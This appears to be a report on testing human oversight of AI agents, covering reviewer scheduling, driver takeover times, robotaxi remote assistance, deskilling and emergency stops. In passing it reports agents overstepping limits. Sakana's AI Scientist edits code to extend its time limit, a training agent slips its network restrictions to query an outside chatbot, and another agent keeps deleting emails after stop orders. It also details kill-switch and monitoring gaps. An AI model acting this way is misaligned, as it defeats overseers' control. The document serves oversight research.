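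The usual reply is that oversight fails because organisations design it badly. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* gives examples of success, including child welfare experts in the UK who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. Changing what they learned before the task or how the information appeared during it significantly affected how well they detected errors. Gaube and colleagues accept that poor design can create an illusion of control, and offer their framework as a way to avoid it.

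The reply refutes the claim that people can't oversee AI, since some clearly can under the right conditions. But few remedies work reliably. Sterz and colleagues say the benefits of training overseers and showing them confidence scores are inconsistent, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected the combined performance of people and AI. The possibility of good design also doesn't answer Green's point about legitimacy, because a rule that only requires a person to be present reassures the public just as much when the design is bad. The insurer can't fairly cite its reviewers as a safeguard until it has measured how many errors they catch.

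### Three practices in a biology laboratory

The experiments so far mostly concern a finished result with a known right answer. Passi and Singh (2026) studied a harder case in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society. They observed scientists in a computational biology laboratory who were testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary research tasks in a scientifically acceptable way. Passi and Singh distinguish three practices: auditing after the agent has finished, monitoring while it works, and steering it by setting its task and limits beforehand.

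Auditing caught an error that a check of the result had missed. The scientists had asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The lead researcher called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong", which the team discovered only when it reconstructed the agent's steps.

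The amount of material limits how well overseers can audit agents. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. An agent's own explanation of its steps is shorter but unreliable, because it can be incomplete or wrong. An audit also comes too late to prevent anything the agent has already done.

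Monitoring can catch errors earlier, but the person has to interpret the work as fast as it happens. To manage this, the lead researcher watched a few telling signs. For example, a walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so one line on a graph should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But this check could still miss an error. One programming language numbers the first item in a list 0 and another numbers it 1, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the graph would still look plausible.

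The evidence for monitoring is the weakest of the three because the team ran its agents under preset conditions and examined the results later. The graph shows what a useful sign might look like, but not whether a scientist would notice it while an agent was working.

When steering agents, it is hard to decide how much to specify. The team debated whether to give agents only the goal and the data, or also the intermediate steps and helper code. Short instructions left room for wrong assumptions, and in one small trial the agent did slightly worse with them. Detailed instructions took effort to write and made the test less informative, since the scientists might be supplying the solution. Limits set beforehand can also fail. When experiments by Sakana AI's "AI Scientist" ran over their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend it.

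One laboratory tested these agents on benchmark tasks, so the results can't show how often such failures occur in daily use. But the fruit fly case affects how an assessor should plant errors. If the insurer counts a recommendation as correct whenever the amount is right, reviewers get no credit for noticing that the agent read the wrong policy, a mistake that would produce a wrong amount for the next claimant. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) likewise argues that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to assess the agents' work as it proceeds.

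### Where to place scarce reviews

Reviewers can't follow every step of a long task, so somebody has to choose which cases and moments they review. Many organisations currently keep tasks short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Two AI systems with almost the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human oversight, depending on how well each identifies the cases it is likely to get wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 audits of medical records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence, which helped determine whether the case went to a clinician. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. Reaching a target of 76% with human help, however,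 required clinicians to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

These percentages also depend on how people review, which Chatrath and colleagues treat as an input to the calculation. The percentages hold only if real clinicians perform as assumed. An insurer using the same method would first have to test how often its own reviewers get a claim right.

Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, study when a person should review an agent's work during one long task. In their model, the agent produces a document in stages and drifts further from what the person wants the longer it works alone. In the simplest version, the expected error is 1 unit at the first stage after a review, 2 at the second, and so on. Each review also takes more work than the last, because there is more to read.

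Suppose the agent writes six pages and a person can review them twice, the second time at the end. The table leaves out the constant by which a review reduces the error.

| Reviews after pages | Expected error | Pages to read |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | (1+2+3) + (1+2+3) = 12 | 9 |
| 2 and 6 | (1+2) + (1+2+3+4) = 13 | 8 |
| 1 and 6 | 1 + (1+2+3+4+5) = 16 | 7 |

If reading took no effort, equal gaps between reviews would be best. If reading a page counts as much as 2 units of error, the totals are 30, 29 and 30, so the first review should come after page 2. Luo and Ding prove more generally that, under their assumptions, the gaps should never shrink as the work goes on. If reading takes enough effort, all the reviews should come at the start.

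They then compared schedules of three reviews over ten stages. For 10 web pages, average quality was 7.7 out of 10 with reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6, and 7.6 with reviews after stages 2, 5 and 8. It was 6.6 with reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9, and 4.4 without any review. For 40 summaries of related research, early and late reviews led to almost the same quality, but late reviews required 60% more reading than the best schedule. The best schedule's advantage over evenly spaced reviews was therefore mainly that it saved reviewers time.

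Language models acted as the reviewers in both experiments, and they were given the intended result. They didn't get tired or overconfident, so the experiments provide little evidence of how many errors people would catch. The scheduling model also assumes that every stage can be revised. If the insurer's agent will send a payment at stage 5, someone has to review the claim before then, even if the best schedule for a document would put the review later.

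Events can trigger reviews as well. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow in which an agent looks for ambiguities before it carries out a plan and asks the user about any unresolved, consequential choice. The agent also reviews its own work after a tool fails, after ten tool uses, or after five minutes of running. These triggers focus reviews on likely problems, but a review for ambiguity works only if the agent recognises that something is unclear. The insurer would therefore still need to check a random sample.

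## Testing whether a person can take over

A reviewer who notices that one of the agent's refusals looks odd may still be unable to help much if the agent fails and 1,000 claims a week need a decision. The insurer's month 12 table of powers says the reviewers can take over "in name". Having them try it would show whether they can do so in practice, and the test should answer five questions.

| Question | How to test it | At the insurer |
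|---|---|---|
| How much time does the person get? | Measure from the warning to the first harm | Hours from the agent's failure to the first overdue payment |
| How much time do they need? | Time unannounced handovers and report the slowest as well as the average | Time from the alert to the first correct decision |
| Do they understand the situation? | Pause the exercise and ask what the system has done and what it will do next | Ask which payments have already gone out |
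| Are there enough people? | Make many cases need help at once | Send a month's difficult claims in one week |
| Do they still have the skill? | Give them the work without the AI | Have them decide claims without a recommendation |

The third question matters because people can respond quickly and still do the wrong thing. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) recommends "freeze-probe" tests for simulators, in which the researcher stops the simulation and asks participants what is around them. It also warns of mode errors, in which a person acts as if the system were in a different mode. For example, a reviewer who thinks a payment is on hold when the agent has already sent it might take over quickly and pay the claim twice. A test that measured only speed would miss this error.

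### How quickly drivers take over

Most measurements of takeover time come from experiments on cars at SAE Level 3 or above, where drivers may look away from the road until the car asks them to drive. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

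| Comparison within the same study | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long rather than short time available | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand rather than alert with nothing else to do | +1.19 seconds |
| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 second |
| Audible rather than purely visual warning | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes and audible warnings each come from five or fewer studies. The first row shows that drivers with more time take longer, so a slow takeover doesn't prove that the driver couldn't have been faster. Testers should therefore give each group they compare the same amount of time. The effect of practice is also a reason to record each person's first attempt separately, since a real emergency may well be the first time they have to take over.

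Takeover time measures only how long a driver takes to begin responding, so it leaves out the time needed to avoid whatever is ahead. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) ends the measurement at the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. In the experiments it compared, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to make this input, but the warning times that the researchers recommended left another 6 seconds after it. Those recommendations ranged from 5 to 15 seconds.

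Averages also hide the slowest drivers. The standard deviation that Zhang and colleagues report, 1.45 seconds, measures how much average times vary between experiments, so it doesn't show how much individual drivers vary. In one study that Liang and colleagues cite, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. If the times in this study follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for such data, about 8% of the drivers would need more than 7 seconds, a warning time that many experiments use, and about 1% would need more than 10. The situation wasn't urgent, so some of the slow drivers could probably have responded faster.

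The main international rule for such cars, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane-keeping systems, normally gives drivers at least 10 seconds to respond to a request to take over before the car starts to bring itself to a stop. The car may start sooner after a severe failure. Mercedes-Benz limited its first Level 3 system to certain stretches of motorway and 60 km/h, partly so that it could give 10 seconds' warning, as de Winter and colleagues explain. Ten seconds is enough for most drivers in these experiments to begin steering or braking, but it is less certain to be enough for them to understand the traffic around them.

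Warnings can also come too early. Liang and colleagues found that giving drivers more time than they need improves results up to a point, then makes them worse, because people may mistake an early request for a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a margin. This would help drivers who need longer if the prediction were good, but researchers are still working out how to predict takeover time from measures such as gaze and heart rate.

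Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded. Those drivers may have been faster because they were watching for trouble, so an insurer or carmaker shouldn't assume its least attentive users would match them.

### Trading control or sharing it

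The takeovers above are examples of traded control, in which the person and the machine do the same task at different times, unlike shared control, in which both act at once. De Winter and colleagues compare the two in a paper written as a debate. It focuses on haptic shared control, in which the driver holds the steering wheel and feels the automation pushing it. This differs from using software to blend the driver's input with the automation's, because the steering wheel stays connected to the car's front wheels.

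Abbink argues for sharing control between the driver and the automation, because a driver who always feels what the automation is doing should notice its limits, stay alert and keep in practice. The most direct evidence comes from a simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, in which the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who shared control stayed on the road, while all those who had handed it over drove off the road.

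De Winter replies that such a badly timed failure is rare, and that keeping people involved also preserves their mistakes. In another simulator experiment, the automation steered around a pedestrian. De Winter uses the results to estimate how many collisions there would be in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. There would be 10 collisions if the automation steered alone, 55 if it shared control with the driver and pushed the wheel hard, and 228 if it shared control and pushed gently. Shared control may also make drivers less careful. In one study, they drove at 113 km/h with steering guidance and 106 km/h without it.

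The curve experiment tests whether a person is ready when the machine fails, and sharing control does better there. The pedestrian experiment mostly tests whether a person should be involved when the machine works, which they often shouldn't be. Petermeijer, who moderates, concludes that trading control suits simple surroundings where the car can give plenty of warning, and sharing control suits places where the car's limits are hard to predict. This hypothesis is reasonable, but Petermeijer also points out that there is little evidence that drivers with their hands on the wheel keep their minds on the road over long periods.

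In month 1, the insurer's agent recommends and a reviewer decides. Abbink would class this as decision support rather than shared control, because only one of them carries out the decision. The insurer therefore can't simply adopt shared control, but the argument for staying in practice still applies to its reviewers.

### Disengagement counts

For years, the best-known public data on handovers came from California's disengagement reports. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a disengagement as a case where the self-driving technology failed or safety required the test driver to take over at once. Companies reported how often this happened and how far their cars had driven, which made it easy to rank them by miles per disengagement.

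The ranking could easily mislead. Suppose two companies have identical cars that disengage once every 20,000 miles in suburbs and once every 1,000 miles in city centres. The first company does 95% of its testing in suburbs and the second does half of its testing there. In 100,000 miles, the first would report about 10 disengagements and the second about 53. The definition of a disengagement also relied on judgment about when safety required a person to take over, so a company with cautious test drivers could look worse than one whose drivers waited to see what the car would do.

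The California DMV, the state's motor vehicle department, did not require the reports for cars operating under a deployment permit, so the reports didn't cover Waymo's commercial robotaxi service. They also counted takeovers without measuring how well people performed them. A test driver who took over late and hit a kerb counted the same as one who took over smoothly.

California ended these reports with new regulations on 28 April 2026. Companies must now report the following, as the State Assembly's paper describes:

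- **Immobilisations:** A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until somebody retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely. The report includes how many minutes the car stood still, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once.
- **System failures:** A malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably. Companies must report each case in which a test driver took over in response.
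- **Hard braking:** The car brakes sharply on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. This applies only to testing.
- **Miles travelled:** These allow others to calculate rates.

All but the third apply to commercial services as well as tests. Including the duration of an immobilisation is an improvement because it shows how long people took to recover the car. But the definition of immobilisation excludes a car that waits for remote advice and then drives on by itself, however long it waits.

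### How many cars per assistant

A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so companies employ remote assistants. At Waymo, they answer questions that a car sends in uncertain situations, and the car can reject their advice. They don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant, or somewhat fewer if parked cars are excluded.

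Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, though they have since relaxed the rule. An operator responsible for the safety of three cars has a different job from a Waymo assistant who waits for questions, so the difference in staffing ratios doesn't mean that Waymo's cars are 14 times as independent.

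Waymo's ratio of one assistant for 43 cars limits how much help its cars can get. If all 70 assistants were always busy, each with one car, an average car would get 1.4 minutes of help an hour. But the ratio doesn't show how often cars request help or what would happen if nobody answered. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. Without that figure, outsiders can't judge whether Waymo has enough assistants.

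Advice can matter a great deal even when it is rarely given. The same report describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was out, after a remote assistant had given the car incorrect information. Companies had assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

An invented fleet shows why a ratio based on average demand is a poor guide to staffing. It has 1,000 cars, each of which needs 2 minutes of help every 5 hours. This keeps about 7 assistants busy:

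1,000 cars × 2 minutes ÷ 300 minutes = 6.7 assistants

With 20 assistants on duty, the company seems to have three times as many as it needs. Then a storm leaves a third of the cars needing help at once. Helping those 333 cars requires 667 minutes of work, which would keep 20 assistants busy for about 33 minutes. The average car waits a quarter of an hour, perhaps in the middle of a junction. To clear the queue in 5 minutes, the company would need 133 assistants.

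Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that each car needs help only once. If the cars needed help again after every 10 minutes of driving, they would keep about 55 assistants busy, and 20 assistants would never clear the queue. The company would have to take cars off the road or give them a way to operate without help.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for a human assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the surge in requests created a backlog, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

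According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, the first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual number and response times grew. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total overstates the effect of the backlog.

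More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Under California's new definition, those 1,500 or so stops wouldn't count as immobilisations, although the State Assembly's paper uses the blackout as an example of immobilisation. Someone relying only on immobilisation reports would therefore miss most of an event in which remote help ran short. The two-minute measure, which the commission had adopted earlier, shows it better.

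City dispatchers also had to wait to reach Waymo. They called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly. Since July 2026, the state has required companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. That standard is useful but covers only the phone line, so a company could meet it while its cars waited much longer for an assistant.

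Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Waymo's changes are consistent with that view. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Both changes should help in another blackout, but they are less likely to help after an earthquake or a flood, when cars may send requests about something other than dark signals.

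A drill should therefore include a kind of surge the company hasn't prepared for. It should also include lost connections, because the blackout disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The order in which assistants help cars matters too. Stanford CIS notes that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so answering the oldest request first might not free the street.

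The insurer faces the same risk over a longer timescale. Suppose a flood doubles its claims to 2,000 a week, and the agent refers 30% of them to reviewers as uncertain instead of 10%. Reviewing those 600 claims at 20 minutes each would take 200 hours, but the reviewers have about 33. Someone who measured only their workload in an ordinary week would not have predicted this shortfall.

### Skill over months

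The number of people available matters less if they have forgotten how to do the work. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial process control. Automation takes over the routine work that kept people skilled and leaves them with the rare, difficult cases. Better automation gives them even less practice before they have to step in. Bainbridge also warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it manually, and that their successors will not have those skills.

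Laboratory evidence supports part of this. In a 1958 experiment described by de Winter and colleagues, people learned to keep a model aeroplane level and came back one or two years later. They did worse at first than at the end of their training, but recovered in about 15 minutes. A claims reviewer could take that long to recover, but a driver with 10 seconds to take over could not. Other research suggests that people forget the steps of a procedure more easily than this kind of continuous control, so the insurer's reviewers may lose more skill than the participants did.

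Evidence from real jobs is harder to interpret. Short-haul pilots, who land more often, flew better by hand in a simulator than long-haul pilots, but the two groups normally flew different types of aircraft. De Winter and colleagues say a convincing test would need one group to give up automation for a long time while another kept using it, which is difficult to arrange.

The best-known recent evidence concerns doctors who look for growths in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. Doctors then used the tool on some days and worked without it on others. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, comparing those from the three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months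 after.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |

The adenoma detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). This is the right kind of measurement for takeover because it shows how experienced people perform without the AI. If the tool caused the fall, then in about one patient in 17, doctors missed an adenoma they would previously have found.

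The study doesn't establish that using AI caused doctors to miss more adenomas. The date decided which examinations used AI, but the study didn't randomise patients between the periods before and after the AI was introduced, and it had no comparison group of doctors who never got the tool. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other differences may remain. The centres also became much busier, with 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Tired or hurried doctors could have missed more adenomas for that reason alone. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so a change in attention may be a better explanation than forgetting. Either would give an assessor a reason to test people without the AI.

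### Whether agents weaken their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents make Bainbridge's problem worse, because overseeing them wears down the abilities that oversight needs. Users have fewer occasions to look for evidence, compare explanations and doubt a plausible answer. They also have to follow long plans while the agent produces fluent, favorable accounts of its own progress. As they tire, they rely on shortcuts. In one study, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

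Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential problem with training. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. If tired overseers approve whatever is easy to skim, training may reward confident summaries and simplified plans, which make the next overseer less careful. The evidence for this loop is much weaker than for the earlier part of the argument, but research has found that people prefer chatbots that flatter them, which makes the loop plausible.

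Some of the other evidence is also indirect, such as early findings of weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those people may have been putting in less effort at the time, without losing the ability to write or to check somebody else's work.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a plan that the person must keep in mind. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first reply explains why overseeing agents is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. A company could check whether people learn by testing the same overseers every few months.

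### Keeping people in practice

Mitchell and colleagues group their remedies into six kinds. The examples in the last column apply them to the insurer.

| Remedy | What it involves | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Making people think before they see or accept the AI's answer | Reviewers record their own decision before the recommendation appears |
| Decision design | Asking for approval only where judgment is needed, and grouping related actions | One approval covers a payment and its letter |
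| Behavioural monitoring | Watching for faster reviews or fewer disagreements, and planting known errors | A supervisor checks whether long files still take longer |
| Training and exercises | Doing the task regularly without AI | Reviewers decide some ordinary claims alone |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, shifts and rotation | Reviewers alternate between assisted and unassisted work |
| Role design | Giving oversight to competent people who don't gain from approving | No bonus for the number of claims closed |

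There is some evidence for individual remedies. Experiments with decision aids suggest that making people commit to an answer before seeing the aid's reduces overreliance, but users tend to dislike systems that do this. Aviation has a precedent for practice without automation. In 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration asked airlines to encourage pilots to fly manually when conditions allow, which shows that a regulator took the risk seriously but doesn't show that the practice worked. Mitchell and colleagues, who devised some of the monitoring measures themselves, call for researchers to test their proposals on agents.

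They acknowledge that monitoring also has drawbacks. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know that quick approvals look suspicious could leave each file open for longer.

Regular work without AI is probably the best remedy for the insurer to start with, because it is also a test. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece published by the World Economic Forum, suggests asking whether the overseer could still do the job without the AI. The insurer could find out by having its reviewers spend a tenth of their time on ordinary claims without seeing the agent's recommendations. At 6 minutes per claim, that would be 33 claims a week.

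The insurer would need many practice claims to detect a decline in its reviewers' accuracy. Suppose their accuracy on such claims fell from 95% to 90%, doubling their errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the insurer would need about 430 claims from before the fall and 430 from after it, or 13 weeks of practice claims each time. It should collect the first set before the agent takes over most of the work, because it can't measure the reviewers' earlier accuracy afterwards.

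## Testing whether the system can be stopped

When an agent is doing harm and nobody can take over its work in time, the remaining option is to stop it. The insurer's table of powers lists the IT department as able to do this on every server, but gives the speed as "Untested". *AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity model for AI agents, sets a standard for an emergency stop: a person can halt the agent quickly, and halting "actually stops the ongoing work". A tester should therefore check whether the work itself stops. Summer Yue ordered her agent to stop three times, but her emails kept disappearing.

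The tester needs to find out how quickly the system stops, who may order a stop, what the stop reaches, what state it leaves behind, what people can undo afterwards and who depends on the service.

### Pausing, throttling, withdrawing permissions and shutting down

People use "stop" for at least four different actions.

| Action | At the insurer | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pause: the agent stops work and can resume it later | The supervisor freezes the queue | Payments the agent has already scheduled may go out |
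| Throttle: the agent works more slowly | The agent may settle only one claim an hour | Wrong decisions continue, at up to one an hour |
| Withdraw permissions: the agent runs but can't take certain actions | The finance department revokes its access to the payment system | The agent can still send refusals |
| Shut down: the system stops running, within a stated scope | The IT department ends the agent on every server | A server may restart it automatically |

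Throttling the agent gives the supervisor time to investigate. The agent normally settles about 5.4 claims an hour, so a limit of one an hour would prevent about four fifths of the possible errors during that time.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains a different advantage of withdrawing permissions, that it works whatever the model produces. A language model only produces output. If someone asks it to send an email, it produces a request, and an ordinary program with access to the email account carries the request out. Revoking that program's password or digital key therefore blocks the action. Yue might have saved her emails this way without running to the Mac mini. However, this method requires somebody to know every permission the agent holds.

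### Who may order a stop

The person who notices a problem often isn't the person authorized to stop the system. Perez describes how California dealt with this at oil refineries after a 2012 fire in Richmond. Any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. The insurer could let any member of staff recommend stopping the agent and let the technician on call order it. It should test this with a drill at night, without telling the technician beforehand.

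People who are allowed to stop a system may not do it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and got caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, although anyone could have pressed the marked button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped somebody else in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Two cases can't show that the campaign worked, but they are a good reason for drills to test whether people decide to press the button.

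The tester should also have someone without authority give the system an order. In another case Perez cites, a stranger adopted the display name of an agent's owner and gave the agent orders. The agent gave up its administrator rights, wiped its files and switched itself off without checking who was asking.

### What the stop reaches

A stop can apply to one task, one copy of the model, every copy a company runs, or every copy anywhere. Stopping every copy anywhere is impossible if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, because anyone who has downloaded them can run a separate copy that the developer can't shut down.

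Even a company's own copies of a model can be hard to shut down. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports experts' doubts about kill switches for large models. These models run across many data centres that are built to keep working when one part fails, and the company may not control all of them.

The insurer can fairly easily test which copies of the agent a shutdown order reaches. It should list every copy, including those on backup and test servers, and give each one a harmless task that leaves a visible trace, such as adding a line to a file every few seconds. The tester then orders a shutdown and notes when each file stops growing. If the agent ran on three equally busy servers and the order reached only one, the other two would still settle about 3.6 claims an hour, and the supervisor might not check again for some time.

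A stop can also affect more people than it needs to. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. A company may hesitate to use a stop if its only option is to shut everything down, so testers should also check whether narrower stops work.

### What surveys of agents and incidents show

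*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 widely used agents and found documentation of a way to pause or stop 20 of them. It found none for four agents that can act autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms only let customers stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to intervene after sending a request and before getting the result.

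These figures describe documentation as of the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents' behaviour, so some of the 20 documented stops may not work, and the other agents may have undocumented stops. A buyer can use the index to decide which suppliers to question first.

Perez examined about 1,400 reports of past harm from the AI Incident Database. Two language models from different companies coded each report independently. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that Perez kept, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, clear legal authority was mostly what was missing for deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, while the technical ability was mostly missing for vehicles, robots and agents.

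The database leaves out many successful stops, because there is usually no incident to report when somebody stops a system before it does harm. The figure therefore doesn't show that stops fail 80% of the time. The finding about what was missing is more useful to the insurer, because its agent belongs to the second group. The insurer has plenty of authority over the agent but has never checked that the switch works.

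### How much happens before the stop takes effect

The number of actions an agent takes between the start of a fault and the moment it stops is the exposure:

exposure = actions per hour × (time to notice + time to decide + time to take effect)

Suppose a faulty update at 9 am on a Saturday makes the insurer's agent misread a common policy clause. The supervisor sees the totals at 9 am on Monday, spends two hours checking files and consulting the head of claims, and then asks the IT department to stop the agent, which takes 35 seconds. By then the agent has settled 268 claims since the update, and the 35 seconds account for about a twentieth of one claim.

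The next table shows what different improvements would achieve.

| Change | Notice | Decide | Take effect | Claims settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 hours | 2 hours | 35 seconds | 268 |
| Instant switch | 48 hours | 2 hours | 0 | 268 |
| Supervisor may decide alone | 48 hours | 10 minutes | 35 seconds | 258 |
| Someone checks every 8 hours | Up to 8 hours | 2 hours | 35 seconds | Up to 54 |
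| Both of the last two | Up to 8 hours | 10 minutes | 35 seconds | Up to 44 |

The insurer would gain most from checking more often, provided the checker can recognise the fault. It may not be visible from totals alone. The insurer could measure how often people miss such problems by planting errors for them to find.

Exposure is a count of actions, so it doesn't show how much harm they would do. At the agent's usual error rate, about 9 of the 268 decisions would be wrong, but a fault that affected every claim would make them all wrong. The assessor should also calculate exposure using the agent's busiest hour and the slowest drill, since a serious fault could well happen when the agent is busy and stopping it is slow.

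The speed of the switch matters much more when a system acts quickly. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital had old, defective code active on one of its eight servers. According to a 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the system made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. That is about 1,500 trades a second, so even a switch that took 35 seconds to work would have let through about 52,000 more trades.

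Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody had designed them as alerts, and staff didn't act on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old code there too and made the problem worse. A drill in which everyone knows which button to press would not reproduce that mistake, so testers should sometimes let staff work out what to stop. Stopping the orders also didn't cancel the trades already made, and Knight lost more than $460 million on shares it had never meant to hold.

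### OpenAI's 35 seconds

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the system stops a job. A monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identifier. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, which arises because the software keeps recent permissions in a temporary store.

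If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the connected jobs, so OpenAI's research jobs lose their model output when the system that supervises them is absent. This is a strong feature that the insurer lacks in month 12, when its agent keeps settling claims in the supervisor's absence.

The figure leaves out several things, however:

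- The clock starts when somebody, or a monitoring system, decides to intervene, so the 35 seconds cover only the last term of the exposure formula.
- Refusing further output doesn't by itself end a program that the agent has already started, or recall a message it has sent.
- Control Room covers research. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking down the services its customers use.
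- OpenAI says the system connects every research job that runs a model, but 凤凰网 reports that it covers all frontier research and that OpenAI is still extending it to other research. An assessor should ask for a list of the jobs it doesn't yet reach.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives a target for the first two terms of the formula. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and a run stops if staff can't clear the alert in that time. If those steps took the full 30 minutes and the switch took another 35 seconds, the switch would account for 2% of the exposure.

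Practice can fall far short of such a target. On 20 September, for example, an agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to a chatbot on the internet. The table gives the timeline that Stan reports.

| Event | Time since the agent's first successful query |
|---|---|
| Monitoring raises an alert | About 12 minutes |
| A staff member acknowledges it | About 15 minutes |
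| Staff end the run by hand | About 2 hours 42 minutes |

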